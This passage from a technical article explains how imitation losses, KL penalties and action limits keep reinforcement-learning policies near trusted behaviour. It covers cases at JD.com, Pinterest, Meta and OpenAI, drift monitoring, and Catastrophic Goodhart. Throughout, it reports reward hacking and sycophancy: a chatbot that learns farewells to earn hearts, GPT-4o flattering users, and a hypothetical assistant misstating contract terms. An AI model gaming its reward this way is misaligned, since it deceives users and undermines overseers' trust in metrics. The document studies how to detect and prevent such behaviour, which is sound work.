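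On nine datasets from simulated walking and hopping robots, replacement raised TD3+BC's average score from 75.3 to 87.7, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. Dropping the logged actions that pointed away from higher value gave 78.7. Replacement without the reduced weights gave 74.3, slightly worse than using the unmodified log. Gains were larger on average for datasets with more poor actions. In maze tasks, replacement raised TD3+BC's score only from 0.2 to 2.0.

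Every version in these tests kept an imitation term, so the results only compare choices of what to imitate. The reward was also the robots' real task score. With a business metric, the critic would give a logged action a low value whenever it scored badly on the proxy, and the method would then discard trusted behaviour exactly where it conflicted with the proxy. The reduced weight is only a partial safeguard, because if it falls close to zero, the learner imitates neither candidate in that situation and only the critic guides it.

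### An imitation loss in a shopping recommender

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD.com and two universities, tested an imitation loss on a commercial system in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*. The system was a *generative recommender*, a language model that takes a shopper's history and generates the code of a product to recommend. It first learned to predict which product each shopper chose next. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then rewarded it for recommending products that JD.com's existing ranking model predicted the shopper would click.

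The imitation loss was the usual cloning loss on the shopper's logged next choice, so it kept the recommender close to shoppers' choices rather than the old system's decisions. However, shoppers could choose only from products they had seen. The table gives results on held-out data at the end of training.

| Training | Next choice in top 10 | Next choice in top 50 | Invalid product codes |
|---|---|---|---|
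| Imitation only | 11.01% | 24.44% | 0.08% |
| Reward only | 10.39% | 22.49% | 0.89% |
| Reward and imitation | 11.06% | 24.14% | 0.59% |
| Selective reward and imitation (AdaGRPO) | 11.63% | 25.43% | 0.27% |

Comparing the second and third rows directly tests the imitation term. Training on reward alone raised the proxy reward, the ranking model's average score for the top ten products, from 0.198 to 0.216, but made the recommender worse at predicting what shoppers wanted. Adding the imitation loss prevented most of that damage, and the proxy reward was higher still at the end of training, at 0.239. The test somewhat favours imitation, because the imitation loss trains the model to predict the next choice, which is also what the test measures.

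The version with both losses had earned a higher reward offline, but it produced no statistically significant change in shoppers' engagement in a live test from 1 to 15 March. Page views rose by 0.09%, the click-through rate fell by 0.09% and time spent rose by 0.01%.

AdaGRPO keeps the imitation loss on every example but adds the reward only where two checks pass. First, the recommender must rank the shopper's actual choice outside the top third of about 50 candidates, so that it has something to learn. Second, the ranking model must put that choice near the top and five products generated for other shoppers near the bottom, which suggests its scores are reliable for that example. A live test from 24 to 31 March showed significant gains of 0.43% in page views, 0.27% in click-through rate and 0.23% in time spent.

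Xu and colleagues caution that the two live tests ran in different weeks against different controls, so the difference between their results does not measure the effect of the checks. Neither test included a version trained on reward alone, so all the evidence for the imitation term is offline.

Some of the offline evidence for AdaGRPO is also weaker than it looks. On examples that pass the first check, the ranking model moved the right product up by 11.4 places out of 50, but a random shuffle would have moved it up by about five, because the check selects examples in which the recommender ranked that product low. Averaging the results for five equal-sized groups of examples, sorted by difficulty, should give the overall figures of 11.63% with the selective checks and 11.06% without them, but it gives 10.7% in both cases.

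The second check catches a ranking model that mispredicts shoppers' choices, but not cases where shoppers do click and the clicks are bad for them or for the firm. Xu and colleagues used only about 175,000 sequences for reinforcement learning, partly because larger training sets led to reward hacking with standard GRPO. They say they have no robust remedy yet.

### Ranking settings at Pinterest

A learner can also stay close to existing behaviour by changing only the production system's settings. Pinterest's ad-ranking system scores each ad by its estimated revenue plus a weighted sum of predicted user actions, such as clicks and purchases. It excludes ads whose estimated revenue falls below a minimum. People had set the weights and the minimum by hand, using the same values for every user.

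Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, trained a policy to choose these settings for each request. They divided the settings into three groups with ten levels each, which gives 1,000 combinations. To collect training data, they used a random combination on at most 0.5% of requests. For each logged combination a, the loss was

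−r × ln π(a|s)

This is a cloning loss weighted by the reward r. Since the log contains every combination equally often, the ideal policy gives each one a probability proportional to its average reward, and the live system then uses the most probable one. The policy formally imitates the log, but the logged choices were random and nobody had reason to trust them, and nothing in the loss pulls the policy towards the hand-set values.

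The live tests varied the reward. The table gives changes relative to the hand-set system, for the traffic on which the policy ran.

| Reward | Revenue | Click-through rate | Clicks over 30 seconds | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue and clicks, same weights for all ads | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |
| Revenue and user actions, weighted by campaign type | −0.16% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |

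With a revenue-only reward, the policy gained a little revenue, but the rate of purchases and other conversions fell by over 6%. That could reduce revenue later if advertisers respond by bidding less, but the tests did not measure this. Adding clicks to the reward produced far more clicks but less revenue. The tests did not include a reward based on clicks alone. Only the reward in the last row, which used different weights for different kinds of campaign, raised clicks and conversions without a significant change in revenue.

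Yang and colleagues dealt with the side effects by rewriting the reward. In campaigns aimed at conversions, for instance, rewarding conversions without the click terms changed the effect on conversion rate from −1.09% to +0.28%. They didn't test a term for imitating trusted settings. Their results show that limiting the set of actions is not enough to prevent harm, because the revenue-only policy could still trade conversions for revenue with only 1,000 combinations available.

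### Bidding controllers at Pinterest and Meta

Pinterest's bidding system gives the learner much less freedom. A conventional controller compares each campaign's results with a target every few seconds and adjusts the bid. The adjustment depends on the current gap, the accumulated gap and how fast the gap is changing, each weighted by a coefficient. In *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026), a learner adjusts the first two coefficients once a day. It can lower each one by a fixed percentage (such as 20%), raise it by the same percentage or leave it unchanged, so it has nine possible actions. The controller still corrects a campaign that spends too fast, whichever action the learner picks.

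For each combination, the learner predicts how much of the budget the campaign will spend and what each click will cost. It puts more weight on cost early in a campaign and more on spending the budget near the end. It considers only the same day's results, so errors in estimates of later days don't affect its critic. The rewards are percentage changes from the production system's results, so matching that system earns a reward of zero. In offline tests, this reward reduced the cost per click by 3.0%, compared with 2.2% for a reward based on absolute figures.

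A small action set also makes offline testing easier. Pinterest spends part of each campaign's budget on random combinations. It then estimates a new policy's results by weighting each logged outcome by the new policy's probability of choosing that action, π(a|s), divided by the random process's probability of choosing it. No weight can exceed 9 when there are nine equally likely actions, but weights could reach 1,000 with the ranking system's 1,000 combinations, and a few outcomes could dominate the estimate.

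In a seven-day live test, cost per click fell by a statistically significant 0.25% and revenue was flat. For campaigns that ended during the test, revenue rose by 0.43% and cost per click rose by 0.18%. Over the two months after launch, cost per click was lower than in a small control group, by 0.98% for campaigns with at least a week left and by 0.72% for the others. Zhou and colleagues did not test the two-month figures for statistical significance.

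Meta had earlier used a related design, described in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which trains the parameters of an existing bidding policy on logged data. According to Zhou and colleagues, the system uses a neural network during training and discards it before deployment. In simulation, the trained policy reliably improved on the original, and the team then trained on production data. The team acknowledges that the method can only find policies that the existing parameters can express, and that offline training is reliable only while the new policy stays fairly close to the old one.

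The Pinterest bidding study shows that a tightly limited learner can improve a live system. It doesn't show what would have happened without the limit, because it has no imitation term and no version with a wider choice of settings. Meta's conclusions are also about the design as a whole, and don't isolate the benefit of staying close to logged decisions.

### Starting from an existing ranker

Engineers can also train a policy to copy the existing ranker and then optimise it with no further imitation. *MORL-A2C* (Vasantlal, Zolla and Zhang, 2026) did this for a food recommender. The policy first learned to pick the existing ranker's top choice for each user. Reinforcement learning then trained it to build a list of 20 foods, with a reward of 1 for each food the user was known to eat and 0.5 for each food that shared at least one health tag with the user.

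On the first of two benchmarks, the score for matching foods to users' health needs rose from 46.1% to 69.6%, while the share of users' held-out foods that appeared in the list fell from 25.6% to 23.6%. On the second, the health score rose from 64.9% to 90.5%, and the share of held-out foods in the list fell from 25.3% to 21.5%. The policy also came to recommend a narrow range of foods, and neither part of the reward discouraged this.

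Vasantlal and colleagues found an error in the original ranker's evaluation code, and correcting it doubled that ranker's measured accuracy on the first benchmark, from 12.7% to 25.6%. Compared with the published figure, their policy would have appeared to improve both health and accuracy. All their results are offline. They didn't train a version without the copying stage, so how much that stage contributed is unknown.

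### Comparing the three approaches

The table compares the approaches on the bidding example, in which the logged bids again centre on 2 cents and the critic scores a bid of 0 highest. The third column is for a critic that exaggerates the differences between bids tenfold, and the last gives the resulting loss if the staff's 2 cents was the best bid.

| Approach | Final bid | Final bid, exaggerating critic | Loss if the staff were right |
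|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation loss, equal weights | 1.0 | 0.18 | 3.3 |
| Changes of at most 0.4 cents | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Copying the staff first, then following the critic | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |

An imitation loss is weighed against the critic's estimates, so a large enough error in the critic can overwhelm it. A limit on the actions holds however wrong the critic is, but it also blocks most of the improvement when the critic is right. Such a limit works only if someone can identify a few settings that are safe across their whole range, which is possible for a bidding controller and much harder for free text. Pretraining gives the learner a sensible starting point but does not keep it there. Meta trained its ad-writing model, AdLlama, with a KL penalty during reinforcement learning to keep it close to its starting point.

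A firm can combine all three. As with AdLlama, though, none of the live tests at JD.com or Pinterest compared the same system with and without an imitation term.

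## Detecting drift in a deployed system

A policy that passed its tests before release can still go wrong afterwards. Its weights stay fixed until someone retrains it, but customers and contract terms change, and each new version learns from data that earlier versions helped to produce. The live tests at JD.com and Pinterest measured whether a new system raised its metrics over a week or two. But monitoring has to detect when a metric has stopped tracking what the firm wants, so it must rely mostly on other measurements.

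### Readings worth taking

The easiest way to check for drift is to measure the policy's KL divergence from the original clone. The firm already logs its assistant's replies, so it can run the policy and the clone over a sample of them and average the k3 estimate. It should do this separately for each type of conversation. Suppose one customer in twenty asks about an annual contract, and the assistant misstates the terms to 78% of those customers but treats everyone else as the staff would. The KL divergence is then 5.1 nats for conversations about annual contracts but only 0.26 nats overall.

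Measuring KL on a fixed set of old prompts as well makes the live figure easier to interpret. If KL rises in live conversations but not on the fixed set, the rise comes from a change in the customers, not in the policy. Reviewers can also use log ratios to choose which replies to read first. In the cancellation example at β = 0.2, misstatements have by far the highest ratios, so a reviewer who sorts by ratio sees them first. The ordering is noisier with real text because longer replies tend to have larger ratios.

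A second reward model can reveal errors in the first, as it does when engineers choose β. It should learn from different data, such as supervisors' ratings instead of prevented cancellations.

A few lines of code can count stylistic habits such as emojis, stock phrases and closing questions. OpenAI found one such habit in its own models. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, because a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate elsewhere.

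The habit then spread through the training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model used the words more than its predecessor did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. The same thing could happen to a firm that retrains its clone on recent logs, because those logs would include the assistant's output as well as the staff's. The new clone would learn the habit, and KL measured from it would no longer reveal the drift.

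Human review is slower but can catch faults that nobody thought to count. If reviewers read 300 random replies a week and raise an alarm at two or more misstatements, they have about an 80% chance each week of detecting a misstatement rate of 1%. When the true rate is 0.1%, they raise a false alarm in about 4% of weeks. A language model could read far more replies, and *RH-Detect* (2026) benchmarks language models as detectors of reward hacking.

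The last measurement is a randomised live test, or A/B test, of outcomes the policy was not trained to improve. For the hypothetical subscription firm, these could be refunds, complaints and whether customers are still subscribed months later. Such tests take a long time and require many customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in complaints from 2.0% to 2.5% of conversations, the firm needs about 14,000 conversations in each group.

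### Training on a reaction button

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction. About 0.1% of messages receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this signal partly because people who left hearts were more likely to be active in the second week after first using the chatbot. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them directly optimised for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

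They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had the same reward for helpfulness and safety and a KL penalty for departing from the starting model, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts.

| Reading | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts, live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
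| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million prompts, and each version answered at least a million. The 95% intervals run from 0.7% to 19% for the smaller weight and from 19% to 37% for the larger. They are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues assigned each user to one version but calculated the intervals as if every prompt were independent.

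The strongest version had learned to say goodbye, and when a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it answered each message with an affectionate farewell. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one in the training data.

Han and colleagues saw reward hacking only in the strongest version, but the counts suggest that it had started in a weaker one. With a weight of 0.1, farewells had already nearly tripled, and the model answered one greeting as though the conversation were over. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Average length changed by 2% at most, so a firm that tracked only length would have missed these changes.

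A KL penalty does little to discourage this sort of change. Raising the share of replies that contain "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% can add as little as about 0.017 nats to the divergence from the baseline. Farewells were already fairly common, and the problem was when the model used them. The paper gives no value for β and has no run without the penalty, so it doesn't show how much worse the behaviour would have been without it.

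The study also shows a risk in using a reward model to approve releases. The correlation of 0.95 came from versions that had not been trained on the reward model's score. In the two versions that had been trained on it, the predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% and 33%, more than the actual rate of hearts, although the model's scores are not on the same scale as real reaction rates. Han and colleagues recommend combining the score with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The live test measured hearts, the same reaction that the training rewarded. Hearts were chosen with user retention in mind, but the paper doesn't report whether users of the three versions came back.

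### Two reward models that disagree

Meta's later work on chatbots with invented personalities relied more on independent measurements. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for social conversation on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from annotators' preferences between replies. The reinforcement learning included a KL penalty measured from a running average of the model's own checkpoints, so the reference moved with the policy.

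After the public launch in July 2024, the team tested each new version for a week against the one in service. It measured *engagement breadth*, the average share of the test period in which a user was active, and *engagement depth*, the average amount of activity among users who were active. Seven of the eight versions improved engagement. The exception was version 12, which left breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and reduced depth by 2.9%.

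Two reward models had given conflicting scores for version 12. The model for user traffic scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, whereas successful versions had usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. The model for internal traffic, which consists of conversations with testers and specialists, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had moved into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They now treat a wide gap between the two models, or an unusually high win rate on either, as a warning. They also keep win rates below 65%, ideally at 60%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits, and engagement rose again.

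If a firm draws two replies from the old version and keeps the one its reward model scores higher, that reply outscores a third random one 66.7% of the time. A version at the 65% limit has therefore improved on the reward model's score slightly less than best-of-2 sampling would. The limit covers only the change from one version to the next, so a firm should also compare each version with its original clone, as with resets.

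The evidence for these numbers is thin. They come from one failure and a handful of successes, and another passage in the paper puts the ceiling at 70%. A real improvement also raises the win rate, so a high one isn't always a bad sign. The disagreement between the models is more informative, because an improvement that all users would notice is less likely to explain it.

Emoji counts alone would have been a poor guide to drift. The share of replies with emojis jumped in both version 11 and version 12, yet version 11 was among the most successful, with an 18.2% gain in depth. Nie and colleagues changed the annotators' guidelines and the training data after version 12, and emoji use then fell.

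A second reward model used as a monitor also goes out of date. A reward model that Meta trained on preferences collected up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in its latest batch but only 57.2% in October's. Adding October's data to the training set raised the October figure to 72.1%. A firm that leaves its monitor unchanged for a year could mistake the monitor's loss of accuracy for a change in the policy.

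A monitor's measured accuracy also depends on the labels used to test it. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. Training raised a reward model's accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% when Nie and colleagues tested it against one randomly chosen label per pair, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Agreed cases are therefore better for measuring progress, though a firm that tests only on them will miss the cases on which reasonable people differ.

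### Why Meta kept user signals out of the reward

Meta also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes or leave a thumbs-up. These models' scores largely agreed with the preference model's and rose from version 7 to version 12, so they gave no obvious warning of version 12's failure. Nie and colleagues chose not to optimise these predictions directly with reinforcement learning.

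Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the model learns to prefer long answers to useful questions. They also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, which favours flattery. The love-reaction study is an example of a policy optimising a signal with that bias.

A reward model can also score well without judging the reply. It can recognise the kind of conversation, since romantic role-play, for example, has a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from requests for images. Or it can rely on whether the user already seemed happy in earlier messages. Meta uses predicted continuations and thumbs-up only to help rank candidate replies for supervised training, which is a milder form of optimisation.

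A policy can keep producing a misleading feature even when that feature can't directly affect the reward. Nie and colleagues deleted every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the earlier messages in each prompt, whose style a language model tends to copy.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The reward model's input still included the cheerful wording that often accompanies emojis, and a policy that learned to write more cheerfully might add emojis as a side effect. Training on prompts with the emojis removed would help separate the two explanations. Either way, monitoring has to include counting emojis in the policy's replies, even after the firm corrects the reward.

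Engagement, the outcome in all of Meta's live tests, is itself a proxy for users' interests. A character that made lonely people dependent on it could raise both the breadth and depth of engagement. The paper reports some benefits other than higher engagement, including a fall in violations of a character's instructions from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8, but no measure of whether users slept, worked or felt better. The tests can therefore detect a policy that exploits the reward model and lowers engagement, but not one that raises engagement and harms users.

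### A launch that passed its tests

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how the company came to release it.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably favoured agreeable replies. The company calls this an early assessment and doesn't report any experiment that removes one change at a time. It also doesn't mention a KL penalty, so the case is evidence about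 monitoring but provides little evidence about imitation priors.

Most of OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the new model. But the live test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating, so a favourable result was weak evidence that the new reward was safe. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although some of its researchers were studying related problems.

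The only warning came from some expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off but did not identify sycophancy as the cause. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

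OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the live test looks good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some volunteers try certain versions early. These changes let reviewers stop a release, which matters more than adding another metric that people can overrule.

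### Outliers in a reward model's features

Counts and targeted tests only detect faults that someone has thought to look for. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) propose a more general alarm, which flags replies that a reward model represents differently from the reference's replies. Before scoring a reply, a reward model converts it into a list of numbers, called internal *features*. Their reward model is trained with an information bottleneck, a term that penalises information in the features that doesn't help to predict people's preferences.

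The method first runs a large set of the reference policy's replies through the reward model and records the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their features. The covariance matrix describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For each new reply with features s, the method then calculates the squared *Mahalanobis distance*:

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

This distance is larger for departures in directions where the reference's replies vary little. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A reply 0.5 from the mean on only the first feature has a D² of 0.25, while a reply 0.5 from the mean on only the second has a D² of 25.

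If the reference's features follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution (unrelated to the chi-squared penalty) with one degree of freedom per feature. This distribution gives the probability that a reply from the reference would be at least as far out as the one being checked. With two features, that probability is 0.88 for the first reply and about four in a million for the second. The method flags every reply with a probability below 0.01, and its overall reading is the share of replies flagged. The reference's own replies should produce a reading of about 1%.

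Miao and colleagues tested the method on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In runs with an ordinary reward model, the flagged share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Replies that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacks were much further from the reference than other replies. Simpler distance measures, which ignore the covariance, did not separate the two groups clearly. Miao and colleagues suggest using the flagged share to choose training settings and to decide when to stop training.

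To use the alarm, a firm would have to train a reward model with the bottleneck, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's features did not reliably correspond to hacks. GPT-4 looked for known kinds of hack, such as excessive caution, repetition and irrelevant answers, so the results may not extend to others. The method also filters the reference's replies to bring their features closer to a normal distribution, which real features need not follow.

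If a reward model in the cancellation example has one feature, the predicted chance that the customer stays, that feature has a mean of 0.451 and a standard deviation of 0.104 among the staff's replies. A misstatement, at 0.95, is 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, past the cut-off of 2.6, and the honest replies are all within 1.5. The alarm would flag 1.0% of replies at β = 0.2 and 7.9% at β = 0.1, exactly the share of misstatements in each case. But it would also flag the honest offer to pause a subscription, which has the same predicted chance as a misstatement, so someone still has to read the flagged replies.

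Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a training penalty in place of KL. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 on helpfulness prompts, the resulting Llama 2 model won 57% and lost 13% against a model trained with the same reward model and a KL penalty. A firm that trains with the distance penalty needs a different way to detect drift, since the policy has been trained to keep the distance low.

Another approach is to monitor the policy's internal activity. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains simple classifiers on this activity as a language model writes. Signs of hacking often appeared there before the final text, which might allow a firm to stop a reply before a customer sees it. The experiments used a single benchmark and a limited range of models, and according to the paper, the classifiers may become less stable when conditions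 change.

### Ship, retrain or roll back

Suppose the invented firm's clone is in service and its engineers train three new versions in turn, all at β = 0.1. Version A uses averted cancellations as the reward. Version B also subtracts 0.5 whenever a detector finds a misstatement. For version C, the engineers continue training from version B and use version B as the new reference, but a software update has broken the detector and nobody has noticed.

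In the table, the first reward model predicts averted cancellations, and the second was trained on supervisors' ratings. For simplicity, we assume the second model's average score equals the true value. The win rates are for A and B against the clone, and for C against B.

| Reading | Clone | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellations averted | 45.1% | 58.5% | 55.4% | 60.1% |
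| KL from its own reference (nats) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| KL from the clone (nats) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 1.05 |
| Win rate, first reward model | – | 76% | 74% | 60% |
| Win rate, second reward model | – | 69% | 74% | 58% |
| Average score, second reward model | 0.449 | 0.431 | 0.553 | 0.556 |
| Misstatements per 1,000 replies reviewed | 1 | 79 | 1 | 23 |
| Handovers to a person | 9.9% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

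The firm should not ship version A, even though it averts many more cancellations and the second reward model scores its replies higher 69% of the time. That win rate measures how often a reply is better and does not reflect how bad the worst replies are. The second model's average score does fall, but so slightly that the firm would need to score about 5,000 conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reviewers would find about eight misstatements in the first hundred replies. The firm should retrain with a corrected reward and write to any customers in the live test who were told false terms.

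Version B is fit to ship, although its win rate is well above Meta's limit of 65%. The two reward models' scores for it agree, their averages have risen, and it makes misstatements no more often than the staff do. The fall in handovers needs attention before release. The firm could add a rule that transfers anyone who asks for a person, then release the version to a tenth of customers while it waits for figures on complaints and refunds.

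Suppose the firm then releases version C after a quick check, and the assistant now misstates the terms to 23 customers in every thousand, up from about one. If the firm relied on its other readings, it would keep version C in service, because the win rates are close to Meta's ideal of 60%, the model has moved only 0.20 nats from its own reference, and its average score is slightly better than version B's. The firm should restore version B the same day, without waiting for complaints, and repair the detector before anyone trains another version.

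## When a policy close to its reference still does harm

Measuring KL from the original clone would have revealed version C's drift, but a policy can stay very close to that clone and still do serious harm. This can happen if the proxy is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount, if the clone's predictions of what the staff would do are uncertain, or if the policy misbehaves in only a few kinds of conversation.

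### A tiny chance of an enormous reward

Suppose the invented subscription firm scored its assistant on the money each customer later paid, and a billing fault sometimes recorded a payment at a million times its true amount. A policy could behave exactly like the staff in all but one of every 100,000 conversations, trigger the fault in that one, and raise its average score by ten times a typical payment.

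In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out when a policy can still do harm under a KL penalty. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if, as x grows, the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite average under the reference, then for any target average proxy reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

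The proof constructs the policy. Let F(t) be the reference's probability of a reward above a high threshold t. The new policy raises this probability to c/t, for some constant c, and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions. Its average reward rises by at least about c, because it earns more than t with probability c/t. The divergence is approximately

KL ≈ (c/t) × ln[(c/t) / F(t)]

With a heavy tail, −ln F(t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. With a light tail, −ln F(t) grows at least as fast as t, and the divergence does not vanish. The table compares a heavy tail, F(t) = 1/t³, with a light one, F(t) = e^(−t), for c = 10.

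| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average reward rises by about 15 in every row with the heavy tail and by about 10 with the light tail. A policy could gain 10 with this light tail at a smaller KL divergence from the reference, but the divergence would still be at least 7.6 nats.

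Kwa and colleagues also prove that a policy with a small KL divergence from its reference can achieve only a small gain in any light-tailed quantity. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, a policy can therefore have an enormous proxy reward and a true value no better than the reference's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. No choice of β prevents it, because the penalised score has no maximum when the error is heavy-tailed.

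The same problem can arise without a KL penalty. Suppose the proxy reward is the true value plus an independent error with a sufficiently heavier tail, and a policy picks at random among outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the chosen outputs falls back to the reference's average, because a very high proxy reward is usually due to the error alone.

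Light-tailed errors X are harmless if they are independent of the true value V. The best policy reweights the reference by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). When X and V are independent, the second factor doesn't affect how V is distributed, so the policy earns as much true value as if the firm had trained on V. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β falls.

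Independence is a strong assumption, and the invented firm violates it badly, since its proxy is exact for honest replies and wrong by 1.95 for the worst one. Even when errors average zero at every level of true value, stricter selection may not keep raising the average true value. In an example from the paper, the true value V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The highest proxy rewards then come almost entirely from outputs with V in that range, so the average true value approaches a finite limit as selection gets stricter. The paper gives this limit as 0, whereas direct calculation gives 1, but in both cases the average cannot rise indefinitely.

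### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling, with 7 billion parameters, and a smaller one with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, and so light-tailed, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed.

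Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also searched for texts that Starling would score very highly. The highest-scoring text they found was so unlikely under the Llama model that a policy sending it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from that model, and the policy's average reward would rise by less than 0.03. A policy that instead sent only the best of every 630,000 or so ordinary Llama texts would gain far more reward for the same divergence.

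These reward models therefore showed little sign of the problem. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a light-tailed score doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed. The result also doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation in similar reward models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those models depended on the true value, as they do in the invented firm.

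Capping the reward is a simple answer to the theorem. If no reply can score more than 1, a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies adds at most 0.00001 to the average. More generally, a standard inequality limits the change in the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 to at most √(KL/2), so a policy 0.02 nats from the staff can't raise the share of customers who stay by more than ten percentage points. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward removes the catastrophe.

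The ceiling has to apply to each reward separately. If engineers instead apply a bounded function to the *average* reward, a policy with a tiny chance of an enormous reward can still bring that function close to its maximum. The KL penalty then favours policies that add this tiny chance and otherwise barely differ from the reference, and their true value stays near the reference's.

A ceiling on rewards can also introduce errors. If a trading system's rewards stop at a fixed limit, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward. This problem doesn't arise for a count of averted cancellations, which is already 0 or 1 for each customer. But while the ceiling prevents the policy from earning an enormous proxy reward for a harmful reply, it doesn't limit the harm itself. A rare reply that led to a ruinous lawsuit could still do great damage, even if the policy's KL divergence from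 its reference were small.

### Imitators that allow for unfamiliar behaviour

Cloning keeps KL(staff‖clone) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy‖clone) small. Together, these don't guarantee that KL(policy‖staff) is small, which is what the firm wants. Suppose the staff never misstate the cancellation terms, and the clone behaves like them except that it misstates the terms once in a thousand replies. KL(staff‖clone) is then only 0.001 nats. If a policy misstates the terms in 1% of replies and otherwise behaves like the clone, KL(policy‖clone) is 0.014 nats, but KL(policy‖staff) is infinite.

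*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this gap is possible and argues that careful reasoning about uncertainty can make it dangerous. The paper considers a *Bayesian imitator*, which averages the predictions of many hypotheses about the people it imitates, weighted by how plausible each is given the data. In a situation unlike any in the data, such an imitator can't rule out strange behaviour, so it gives that behaviour some probability, which reinforcement learning can then increase.

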